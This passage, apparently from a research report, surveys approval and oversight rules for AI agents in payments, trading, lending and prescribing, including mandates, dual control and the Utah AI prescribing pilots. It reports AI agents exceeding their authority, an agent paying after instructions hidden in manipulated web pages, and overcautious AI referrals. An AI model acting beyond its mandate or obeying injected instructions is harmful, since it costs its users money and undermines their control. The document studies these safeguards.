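The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* lists this work as in progress and names no finished specification. A merchant can build on AP2 version 0.2 or the Verifiable Intent draft today, but FIDO's members may change either design before they adopt it. Mastercard and Visa lead the payments group, which makes wide adoption by card companies more likely and makes card payments the natural first case.

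### Keeping count of a budget

Neither design fully solves Madhira's problem of keeping a running total. AP2 has a budget limit and requires whoever checks it to add up earlier purchases. That works if one wallet handles every payment. But suppose Chen signs a mandate for $300 of groceries a month and allows two cards held by different wallets. If each wallet sees only its own payments, each could approve $200, and the agent would spend $400.

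EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, has proposed a shared record of what a customer authorized. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. EMVCo's draft framework, released on 1 September (EMVCo, 2026), introduces "Intent Services", which companies involved in a payment could use to register, look up and update the record before, during and after a purchase.

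In the grocery example, both wallets would check the same record. It would show the first wallet's $200 payment, so the second would refuse to make another $200 payment. Like Schrock's store of used approvals, the service would have to check and update its record in one indivisible step. The record could also help with subscriptions and refunds. A wallet should presumably add refunds back to the budget.

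Whoever runs a shared record would learn a good deal about what people plan to buy. Card companies would also need a rule for payments that arrive while the record is unavailable, since approving them risks overspending and refusing them could block a legitimate purchase. A one-off purchase like Chen's shoes needs the shared record less, because the customer can set the limit with a single signature and one wallet can refuse a repeat.

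EMVCo intends Intent Services to complement the signatures in designs such as Verifiable Intent, so a payment company could use both. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and flag payments that involve them. Separately, it put a draft digital payment credential out for public review until 23 July. In AP2's examples, a customer's device already uses this kind of credential to sign a mandate.

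The framework is a basis for possible specifications and, as Subscription Insider notes, creates no new requirements for merchants that sell subscriptions. Comments on it closed on 30 September. Two days later, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported a survey in which 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorize payments. For now, approval with the customer present may therefore matter more than the elaborate arrangements for when the customer is absent.

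### Treasury, securities and lending

All of these designs start from a person buying something from a merchant, though Fourez briefly mentions procurement and cross-border payments for organisations. AP2 can describe payment methods other than cards, and its roadmap includes bank transfers and digital currencies, but supporting a new payment method would not make it suitable for the $2.4 million wire.

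The wire has no basket or merchant-signed checkout. The nearest equivalent is an invoice, which is what a fraudster would forge. Because the money belongs to the company, the bank needs to know that the company's policy lets Chen approve the wire and that a second person has also approved it. AP2's mandates come from a single user, and its standard limits don't cover the number of approvers or the version of a company's policy. Developers can define new limits, but recipients must reject a mandate with a limit they don't recognise, so every recipient would have to understand the new ones.

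The EU's 2018 regulation lets banks skip the consumer authentication steps for dedicated corporate payment systems if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. One such system is EBICS, which companies in Germany, France, Austria and Switzerland use to send payment files to their banks. Under its distributed signature feature, the bank holds a file until the required people have signed it electronically, and the bank can distinguish people who may sign alone from those who need a co-signer.

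EBICS already provides much of what Chen's company needs, including dual control that the bank itself checks. It predates AI agents, so it doesn't identify the agent that proposed a payment or record how the payment appeared on a signer's screen. A company using EBICS with agents would need to keep the agents' credentials separate from the signers' keys.

To approve an order to buy shares, a person would need to see the security, the quantity, the highest acceptable price and how long the order stays open. The final cost depends on the market, so approving even one order means approving a set of limits. AP2's limits on amounts and dates could express part of this, but its item list and merchant checks are designed for a shop with fixed prices.

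In lending, the authorization that matters comes from the lender rather than the customer. A borrower's signature shows that the borrower wants the loan. When an agent recommends refusing it, the record needs to show which of the lender's employees reviewed the application, what information they had and whether they could overrule the agent. A customer's mandate has no fields for these details.

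## What do financial regulators require of automated payments, trades and loans?

Financial regulators control automated actions in two main ways. They require a person to approve each action before it takes effect, or they let software act alone if the firm sets limits in advance, can stop the software and names a manager who is responsible for it. Trading rules mostly let software act alone under these conditions, while large bank payments usually need a second person's approval.

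### Trading: limits, a stop function and a named manager

The main US rule for automated trades is the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block any order that would take the broker or its customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. It must also reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size looks wrong. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply, but the rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders.

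In 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, had no working limits to stop faulty software from sending repeated orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old, unused function, and the new code reused the setting that activated that function. When the market opened on 1 August, the old function kept sending orders without registering that earlier ones had gone through.

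Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve. A limit could have stopped the trades, but Knight's $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up was not connected to the software sending the orders.

The market access rule was already in force when Knight's error occurred, and the case became the SEC's first under the rule. Knight's staff had received 97 automated emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

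A human check would have been more useful earlier, when Knight installed the code, because installation, unlike a share order, can wait for a colleague's review. The SEC found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets standards for algorithmic trading, requires someone designated by senior management to authorize each new trading algorithm and each substantial update. The algorithm then trades within limits on price, order value, volume and the number of messages it sends. The firm must also be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality".

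Two other rules require human action after something unusual happens. When a strategy has run a preset number of times, the system must switch it off until a designated employee turns it on again. If a control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the risk team must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it. An AI trading agent could work under the same arrangement, with signed approvals required for updates, restarts and overrides but not for ordinary orders.

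EU trading records already distinguish people from software. When a firm reports a trade to its regulator, one field identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision, and another identifies the person or algorithm that executed it. Neither field shows who authorized the algorithm, so the regulator has to ask the firm.

### Large payments: a maker and a checker

Banks and corporate treasuries commonly use maker-checker approval for large payments. One employee, the maker, enters the payment, and another, the checker, releases it. Jordan Chen's $2.4 million wire is subject to the same dual control, except that the treasury's agent is the maker.

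Supervisors expect such controls but do not prescribe them for every payment. The Basel Committee's core principles for banking supervision list dual control and double signatures among the checks supervisors should look for, but set no amount above which a payment needs two people. Swift, which carries many international payment messages, requires its users to separate the duties of the staff who operate its systems and to attest to their security every year. A bank that lets one person send large payments is therefore more likely to violate its supervisor's expectations or its network's rules than a specific law.

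In the US, the law on business wires gives companies a financial reason to accept dual control. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure for checking payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from a fraudulent order that passes. In 2010, thieves wired $440,000 from the account of Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that had declined its bank's offer of dual control. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the company must bear the loss.

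A checker can still miss a mistake, as happened at Citibank in 2020. The payment message also records little about the approval. Many banks now use ISO 20022, a family of standard formats for financial messages. Its format for instructions from a company to its bank has an optional authorization entry. A standard code in that entry can indicate that the company has already approved the whole file, or that each payment still needs approval, but the code doesn't identify the approvers.

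The format banks use to send each other customer payments has fields for the payer, the payee, the banks and the amount, but no dedicated field for an approver. Chen's bank may know who released the wire because Chen signed in to its system or signed the file under a scheme such as EBICS, but the payee's bank receives no proof that Chen released it.

### Loans: reasons and review after the decision

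Lending rules focus on what happens after a refusal. In the US, Regulation B requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and to give the specific reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty is the same whether an employee or a program made the decision.

When a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive lets the applicant ask for a person to explain the assessment and review the decision. The directive applies from 20 November 2026 and adds to the general rules on credit scoring in the GDPR and the AI Act. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes similar rights to be told about automated decisions and to request human review.

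Reviewing refusals only on request costs less than having a person approve each one before it is issued, but it helps only the applicants who ask. By the time a reviewer overturns a refusal, the applicant may have lost the house or car the loan was for.

### Britain's payment rules

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), conducted for the FCA, examined how AI could change consumer finance and drew on 140 written submissions. It sets out five roles for a person working with an AI system: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorizes actions that the AI has prepared, while an observer sets limits and monitors the results as the AI acts. Moving from approver to observer means moving from the first method of regulation to the second.

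Mills found that the payments rulebook assumes a human will approve payments. In open banking, which lets outside firms start payments from a customer's bank account, the customer has to click "approve". Consent can be limited in time and scope, but Mills concluded that this form of consent can't work for an agent that acts over days or weeks.

The underlying law is a little more flexible. The Payment Services Regulations 2017 let a payer consent in advance to a series of payments, such as a Direct Debit for a gas bill. Under a Direct Debit, though, the bank knows which business will collect the money. An agent may choose which business to pay, and the bank has no standard way to check that the choice falls within the customer's instructions and that those instructions still stand. Britain also has no register of the companies that run agents, so a firm can't easily tell a genuine agent from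 an impostor.

Mills expects firms to respond to unclear liability by asking for more approvals. A bank that can't tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent will probably require the customer to confirm every step with the bank. That would protect the bank but leave the customer with little benefit from using an agent.

*Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (GoCardless, 2026) describes a live test in which an agent discusses a donation with a supporter of the charity Trussell and sets up a Direct Debit. The donor still confirms it, in a checkout inside the chat. GoCardless concludes that bank payments suit agents better than cards do, which favors its own bank-payments business. The test shows that one confirmation can cover a series of later payments under existing rules, but not what happens when an agent picks the payee while the customer is away.

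#### A trust framework

Mills recommends that the FCA lead work on a framework for agents in finance. An agent would need valid instructions from the customer and a mandate that firms could verify, with a defined scope, limits and a way to revoke it. Firms could then check the agent's authority in real time without asking the customer to log in again. Mills prefers to build these standards into open finance, the planned extension of open banking to products such as savings and insurance, but warns that agents could become widespread before this is done.

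The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), published on the government's website in July, recommends a similar "trust framework" for payments. The framework would settle who is accountable when agents transact, establish common ways to identify agents, and set technical standards for authentication. Under the plan, industry would lead the work on standards first, and the government would change the law where necessary.

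The Treasury hasn't committed to building the recommended framework, but it has asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for payments need to change for agents. The FCA had already said in March that it would consider whether agent payments need new or different regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026).

#### The FCA's November guidance

For now, the FCA relies mainly on holding firms and managers accountable. Its guidance of 24 November tells firms to prepare for customers who use an AI agent to act for them. According to The Paypers, firms should work out how to recognise an agent, which consents are in place, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. They should also consider whether to accept payments from agent-controlled digital wallets, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

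A bank receiving an instruction from Chen's shopping agent would therefore have to decide for itself what counts as proof of Chen's consent. One bank might accept a signed mandate like those AP2 defines, while another might insist on calling Chen.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to oversee the AI in their area and understand its risks. The FCA can fine firms and ban individuals from regulated work. According to Legal 500, it also plans to apply its existing rules for reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses.

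Mills found that no firm wanted to change the system of personal accountability for senior managers. But Mills expects the system to come under strain once AI prepares actions for approval or acts within limits, because responsibility for a particular outcome becomes harder to trace. A signed approval would help show who released a payment, but not whether a manager had taken reasonable steps to make the approval process work.

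Technology companies may fall under the same rules. The FCA warned that calling a business a technology provider doesn't exempt it if its product includes payment services or financial advice. The guidance coincided with the British launch of Meta's Muse agent, which can make online purchases and renew car insurance but, unlike the US version, can't see a user's bank balance. Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026) reports that Meta wants to connect Muse to British banks once it has spoken to regulators and obtained any licences it needs.

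The FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents in October. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026), the regulators ask businesses to consider how a consumer gives an agent permission to act and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

### The United States and Singapore

US regulators have mostly applied existing rules. In its December 2025 oversight report, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority a user intended. It suggested that firms consider where to keep a person "in the loop" and how to track and restrict what agents do. The report created no new legal requirements and didn't list actions that need approval.

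In June 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposed rule that would have made brokers and advisers deal with conflicts of interest in the predictive software they use with investors. The proposal wouldn't have required human approval either. The market access rule still applies to orders, whether a person or an AI agent generates them.

In joint guidance on authentication from 2021, the federal banking agencies asked banks to control access by software as well as people, but the guidance predates today's AI agents and doesn't define an approval record. In August 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) asked who may act as a consumer's "representative" when requesting account data. Its answer could affect which agents can see a bank balance, though that access wouldn't authorize them to spend the money.

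In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Human oversight and other controls would depend on the rating. The allied cyber agencies also advise classifying by risk, but they apply this to actions rather than systems. A payment agent with a high rating under the MAS guidelines might still make many small payments that don't need approval.

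### Who bears the loss?

The customer, the bank, the merchant and the AI agent's provider could all dispute a mistaken payment. In a YouGov survey reported by GoCardless (2026), 44% of British adults thought the agent's provider should put a payment mistake right, while 22% would hold the payer responsible for having given permission. Payment law, however, starts with whether the customer authorized the payment.

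The UK's 2017 payment regulations and the EU's second Payment Services Directive treat a payment as authorized only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A customer whose card or login was lost or stolen may have to bear the first £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU, and a grossly negligent customer may have to bear all of it. All but the smallest companies can agree with their banks to drop some of these protections.

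In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for unauthorized electronic transfers from their account to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning of the loss or theft, with higher limits for later reports. Under an exception in the official commentary, if a consumer gives someone a card or login and that person exceeds the authority given, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. This exception could matter a great deal for agents.

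The commentary gives family members and co-workers as examples. A court might treat the company behind an agent as such a person, or treat the agent as the consumer's own tool. The consumer could bear the loss under either reading. A separate rule limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, but the limit doesn't apply if the user had actual or apparent authority.

The table applies these rules to Chen's personal shopping agent, which may spend at most $100. Courts have not yet settled most of these questions for AI agents.

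| What happens | UK and EU | US bank account (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals Chen's login and pays himself | The bank normally refunds Chen | The bank normally refunds Chen above the limit that applies |
| The agent spends $300, and the bank knew the limit | Chen has a strong case for a refund, having never consented to $300 | Unclear; Chen can argue that the bank had notice of the limit |
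| The agent spends $300, and only the agent's supplier knew the limit | Unclear; the bank saw an apparently valid instruction | Chen probably bears the loss, unless the supplier pays |
| The agent spends $94 on poor shoes | Chen probably bears the loss, apart from any claim against the shop or supplier | Same |

The British law firm Ashfords argues in *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* that the hardest cases are those in which an agent makes a wrong payment while staying within a broad permission. For example, it might pay a genuine invoice twice, or choose a fraudulent shop because of manipulated web pages. Making customers bear every such loss would discourage them from using agents, but useful agents could become too expensive to offer if suppliers had to bear every disappointing result.

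Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse consumers whom criminals trick into making bank transfers, up to £85,000 a claim. The rules describe a consumer who was deceived, so it is unclear whether they protect someone whose AI agent made a transfer because of instructions hidden in a web page.

Under an existing rule, if the agent's supplier is licensed in Britain or the EU to start payments from customers' accounts, the bank refunds an unauthorized payment first and can then recover the money from the supplier if the supplier was at fault. The FCA's warning about licences therefore matters to banks as well as to technology companies.

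### Would a signed mandate change the outcome?

A signed mandate would help Chen most when the bank has received it and the agent exceeds its limit. In Britain and the EU, the bank would have trouble arguing that Chen consented to a $300 payment when its own records contained a signed limit of $100. If only the agent's supplier held the mandate, it would be weaker evidence against the bank, though Chen could still use it against the supplier.

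The effect is less certain under Regulation E. The commentary lets a consumer avoid liability by notifying the bank that transfers by a particular person are no longer authorized. A mandate limits authorization from the start rather than withdrawing it, so a court or the CFPB would have to decide whether it counts as notice. Banks could settle this by agreeing in their contracts to refuse payments outside a mandate.

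Chen's signature on the limits helps the bank if Chen disputes a payment within them. British and EU rules require the payment provider to show that a disputed payment was authenticated, and a record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't always enough to prove consent. The signature would be better proof. If the agent bought overpriced shoes for $94, Chen would find it harder to deny having authorized the purchase.

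EU and UK law offers some protection when the merchant starts the payment, or the customer starts it through the merchant. The customer can claim a refund within eight weeks if they agreed without knowing the exact amount and the charge is more than they could reasonably have expected. A $94 charge is easy to expect under a mandate with a $100 maximum, which makes a refund harder to claim, so a tighter limit would protect Chen better.

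Companies in the US may benefit most clearly. Under Article 4A, a bank that relies on an agreed security procedure must also show that it followed any written limits the customer set on which payment orders it may accept. If Chen's company had told its bank in writing to refuse wires above $100,000 without two approvals, and the bank released a fraudulent $2.4 million wire with only one approval, the bank could not use the security procedure to pass the loss to the company. But if both approvers had signed because they believed a forged invoice, the wire would be authorized and the company would normally bear the loss.

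## What sign-off does healthcare require?

US law requires a doctor who electronically prescribes certain drugs, such as opioids, to prove their identity in advance, review specified details on the screen and sign with two kinds of credential. These requirements include most of what Schrock proposes for large wire transfers. Most other medical decisions require much less, even when a mistake could kill the patient.

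### Signing an opioid prescription

Controlled substances are drugs, such as opioids and some sedatives, that the law restricts because people misuse them. Part 1311 of the US Drug Enforcement Administration's (DEA) regulations, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010), is binding law that lets doctors prescribe them electronically. A prescription is invalid if the software doesn't meet the rules, or if a required function was switched off when the doctor signed.

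A surgeon who wants to send a patient home with twenty oxycodone tablets first needs a signing credential. An independent doctor gets one from a federally approved company, which checks the doctor's identity and issues the credential through two channels, such as post and email. A hospital can instead have its own staff compare the surgeon's photo ID with the person in front of them and confirm that the surgeon's state licence and DEA registration are current.

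Two people must then grant the right to sign. In a hospital, one department lists the permitted prescribers and two people approve the list. In a separate department, one person enters the permissions and another activates them. A single dishonest administrator therefore can't enrol an invented doctor. Schrock's format has no such rule for enrolling approvers.

The prescription itself goes through five steps:

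1. The surgeon or a member of staff enters the details.
2. The software displays the date, the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions, any refills, and the surgeon's name, address and DEA number.
3. The surgeon marks the prescription as ready to sign. If anyone changes these details afterwards, the surgeon must review them again.
4. While the details are still on the screen, the software warns that the next step is a legal signature. The surgeon then authenticates with two of three things: a password, a biometric such as a fingerprint, or a device separate from the computer.
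5. The software digitally signs and archives the prescription, then sends it to the pharmacy. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

A surgeon can sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient and the surgeon has marked each one as ready. This stops a tired doctor from signing a whole ward's prescriptions with a single fingerprint.

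### What staff may prepare

US drug law allows a doctor's "agent" to enter a prescription, but only the doctor may sign it. An agent is a person acting for someone else, such as a nurse, and the rules don't mention AI. If an AI system filled in the prescription, the doctor would still have to review and sign it. The doctor also remains responsible for mistakes in what others entered.

Doctors may not lend their device or share their password. If the device has a button that the surgeon must press, it blocks an AI agent on the surgeon's computer, as a touch-operated security key would. A code that the surgeon reads from the device and types in protects less well, because software on the computer could intercept it.

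### What the pharmacy can check

A surgeon may sign a prescription with a personal private key and send the signature along with it. The pharmacy's software must then verify the signature and check that nobody has revoked the surgeon's certificate. Schrock wants a bank to check Jordan Chen's approval in much the same way.

However, the rules also allow a simpler method. The prescribing software can sign the prescription with its own key, keep the signed copy and send the pharmacy a version with a field indicating that the surgeon signed. The pharmacy's software checks that field or shows it to the pharmacist. Either the last company to handle the message before the pharmacy or the pharmacy's own software then signs the copy that arrived. The pharmacy can later prove what it received, but it has to rely on the prescribing software and the network for whether the surgeon signed.

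To support that trust, the DEA rules require an independent auditor or an approved certifier to examine both the prescribing and pharmacy software before use, then again every two years or whenever a relevant function changes. The software must also analyse its own logs daily. Each doctor receives a monthly list of the controlled substances prescribed in their name, which gives them a chance to spot a forgery. Chen's company could add a similar list of wires at little cost.

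Under Part 1311, pharmacists prevent double dispensing by checking records. The rule has no single-use number like the nonce in Schrock's format. If an electronic prescription fails to arrive and the surgeon prints a replacement, the printout must name the original pharmacy, and the pharmacist who receives it must find out whether that pharmacy has already filled the electronic prescription.

The rules also specify what the screen must display, but they don't require evidence of what it displayed for a particular prescription. An auditor can test the software but can't later prove what the prescriber saw.

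Even so, doctors have adopted the system widely. Surescripts, which runs a large US prescribing network, reported that the share of controlled-substance prescriptions sent electronically rose from 38% in 2019 to 73% in 2021. Much of the growth followed legal pressure. Many states made electronic prescribing compulsory, and Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people, now expects prescribers to send at least 70% of the controlled-substance prescriptions under its drug plans electronically. Doctors who write few such prescriptions are exempt. Two-factor signing is therefore workable on a national scale, at least for controlled substances, which make up a minority of prescriptions.

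### What a signature means

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own signature rules, known as Part 11. They apply to records that FDA regulations require, such as a drug factory's batch records or clinical trial data. They don't generally cover a doctor's orders for a patient.

Under Part 11, a signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. The system must link each signature to its record so that nobody can move the signature to another record by ordinary means.

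The statement of meaning would be useful in a hospital. If an AI system drafts an order, a pharmacist checks it and a doctor approves it, a list of names doesn't show who authorized the treatment. Schrock's format avoids the problem because every signature in it is an approval or a refusal.

Part 11 requires weaker proof. A company that controls access to its system can let people sign with an identification code and a password, and someone who signs several records in one session only has to enter one of the two after the first signature. Part 11 doesn't require a digital signature in such a system, so an outsider may have to rely on the company's own records to check a signature.

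### Proposals, plans and orders in FHIR

Hospitals increasingly exchange data using FHIR, a standard from the health data body HL7. A request in FHIR has an "intent" field, which could separate an AI system's suggestion from a doctor's decision. Suppose an AI system thinks a patient needs a higher dose of a blood pressure medicine:

- A *proposal* suggests the new dose and authorizes nobody to act.
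- A *plan* records that someone intends the change to happen, still without authorizing anyone to carry it out.
- An *order* authorizes others to act.

A hospital's pharmacy system could refuse to dispense medication unless the request is marked "order". That label indicates authorization but doesn't prove it, because any software with permission to write the record can set it. FHIR also allows a request to name a device as the requester.

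FHIR's Provenance record can supply some of the proof. It can list the AI system as the author of a request and a named doctor as the person who verified it, with an optional digital signature that includes the signer, time and purpose. Hospitals that want to check one another's signatures must agree on how to format the request before hashing it, as a company and its bank must for a wire transfer.

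A companion standard, CDS Hooks, defines an event called "order-sign". When a clinician is about to sign, the hospital's record system can send the draft orders to an outside service, which replies with advice such as a warning about a drug interaction. The advice isn't binding, and clinicians often dismiss drug alerts. The event would be a natural point to ask for a second approval, but it doesn't produce a signed approval.

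No FHIR profile in general use both marks an order as drafted by AI and approved by a named clinician and requires the receiving system to check those facts. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* comes closest. It provides labels for data that AI produced or influenced and a way to record human involvement, but the labels are not signatures. Most US prescriptions reach pharmacies through a different standard, NCPDP SCRIPT, so a FHIR Provenance record made in a hospital may never reach the pharmacy.

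### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah lets companies test AI prescribing under temporary agreements, in which the state promises not to enforce certain professional rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) covers Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Officials and the company signed it in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in the title. The state's announcement, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country.

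A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. Doctronic's software checks Surescripts for a more recent prescription, then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days. It refers complicated cases to a physician. The software may not start a medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

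A physician had to approve each renewal for the first 250 patients before it went to a pharmacy. Physicians would then review every decision afterwards for the next 1,000 patients, and after that 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Utah has since tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the move to the next phase.

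The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the pilot was still in its first phase in April, with a physician approving every renewal. The AI was not yet allowed to act autonomously, although the announcement had described it as autonomous.

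TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, or between six and seven of every hundred requests overall, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Without prior physician approval, the AI would have sent those renewals to a pharmacy before anyone asked for the missing information.

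The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, and physicians thought 31% of those referrals were overcautious. According to State of Utah slides for the licensing board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks. But agreement between reviewers doesn't show that either is right, and the published percentages don't measure how patients fared.

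### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October, Utah went further and let an AI issue initial prescriptions, in a pilot of Nolla Health's acne service (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients scan their face and give their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses a treatment. It chooses from eight medicines, all applied to the skin (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*).

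The software must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Utah's AI office says it is generally less willing to allow a test when the possible harm is greater or harder to undo, which is similar to the criteria for high-consequence actions.

Review again becomes lighter in stages. A physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and reviews those for the next 400 weekly, after they go out. The physician then checks a sample of at least 10% each month. The state's own description of the first stage is stricter, requiring two independent physicians to approve each prescription. To leave that stage, a company must show at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians and no missed safety exclusions. Doctronic's 91% would have fallen short, although the state published the 95% threshold for new treatments,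 not renewals.

The first stage includes too few cases to rule out rare dangerous errors. If physicians find none in 100 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, or about 1.2% if they find none in 250. Later, if one of a thousand prescriptions in a month is dangerous, a random 10% sample has a one in ten chance of including it.

Sampling can reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones. That may be acceptable for acne creams. Their likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times*. The same schedule would be harder to defend for a drug whose helpful and harmful doses are close together. The state also requires the company to return automatically to physician review of every prescription after a severe adverse event or critical failure.

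The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the Division of Professional Licensing and Nolla* also forbids Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. This ban responds to a criticism of the earlier Doctronic pilot. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford had argued that Doctronic's contract left the company's accountability for injuries unclear.

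Two other pilots began under the same programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI, which renews long-term medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness, which drafts pelvic floor exercise plans. Both start with prior review by a licensed professional.

### A physician's name without a physician's approval

Every AI prescription in Utah carries a licensed physician's name and national identifier. The state says a physician approves each one "either directly or through the protocol" set for the AI. In the first phase, the named physician is responsible for reviewing the prescription. Later, the named physician may have agreed only to a set of rules, which is closer to a mandate than to action-level approval.

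In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promises not to discipline clinicians whose only part in a renewal is to be the "named prescriber" and who don't interact with the patient or another provider. Under Part 1311, by contrast, only the named prescriber can sign.

Pharmacists get a label identifying each Doctronic renewal as AI-generated, and they can refer any of them to a physician. But the agreement doesn't require the label to distinguish renewals a physician has approved from those no physician has seen. It also doesn't define a signed record of the physician's approval, although it describes in detail how patients prove their identity and promises logs of the AI's decisions. Such a record would let a pharmacy set its own rule, such as accepting unreviewed renewals for an allergy tablet but not for a blood thinner.

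Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". Doctronic, by contrast, argues in its proposal that many doctors already renew long-term medicines without speaking to the patient, and that delays cause people to miss doses. The monthly reports that Utah requires could help test this argument. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that most states' professional laws still assume that a licensed human issues prescriptions, so a pharmacy in another state may not be able to accept one from Utah's AI.

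### Denying coverage

Insurers also make decisions that affect treatment. Before paying for an operation or an expensive drug, they often require prior authorization, in which the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary. Several states now restrict the use of AI in these decisions, but the restrictions apply mainly to denials, and insurers can usually automate approvals.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the patient's own history and circumstances, and AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Other states followed in 2025 with rules of different strength:

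| State | Rule |
|---|---|
| Texas (SB 815) | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
| Arizona (HB 2175) | A medical director must review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment |
| Maryland (HB 820) | AI may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska (LB 77) | AI may not be the sole basis for a medical-necessity denial |

Nebraska's wording most easily allows a token human review, because a reviewer who accepts the AI's recommendation in seconds could arguably provide the second basis for the decision. Arizona's rule addresses this directly, but someone still has to show that the director exercised judgment.

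California requires a denial sent to a doctor to name the professional responsible. This gives the doctor someone to call, but it doesn't show that the professional opened the patient's file. None of these laws defines a signed record that links the reviewer to the material reviewed and that an outsider's software could check. They also generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay workers' medical costs directly, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules.

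Medicare is testing a similar division of labour in its WISeR model, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. AI can support an approval, but a licensed clinician must make any decision to deny. Medicare pays the companies partly based on how much spending they prevent, so the clinician may work for a business that earns more when requests are denied. Medicare says it also adjusts payment for quality, but requiring the clinician's signature wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

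A separate federal rule requires many insurers to give a specific reason when they deny prior authorization and, from 2027, to support electronic requests through FHIR. These FHIR connections could carry proof of who made each decision, though the rule doesn't require it.

### Software that acts by itself

Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the professional independently review the reasons for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions, saying it would not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

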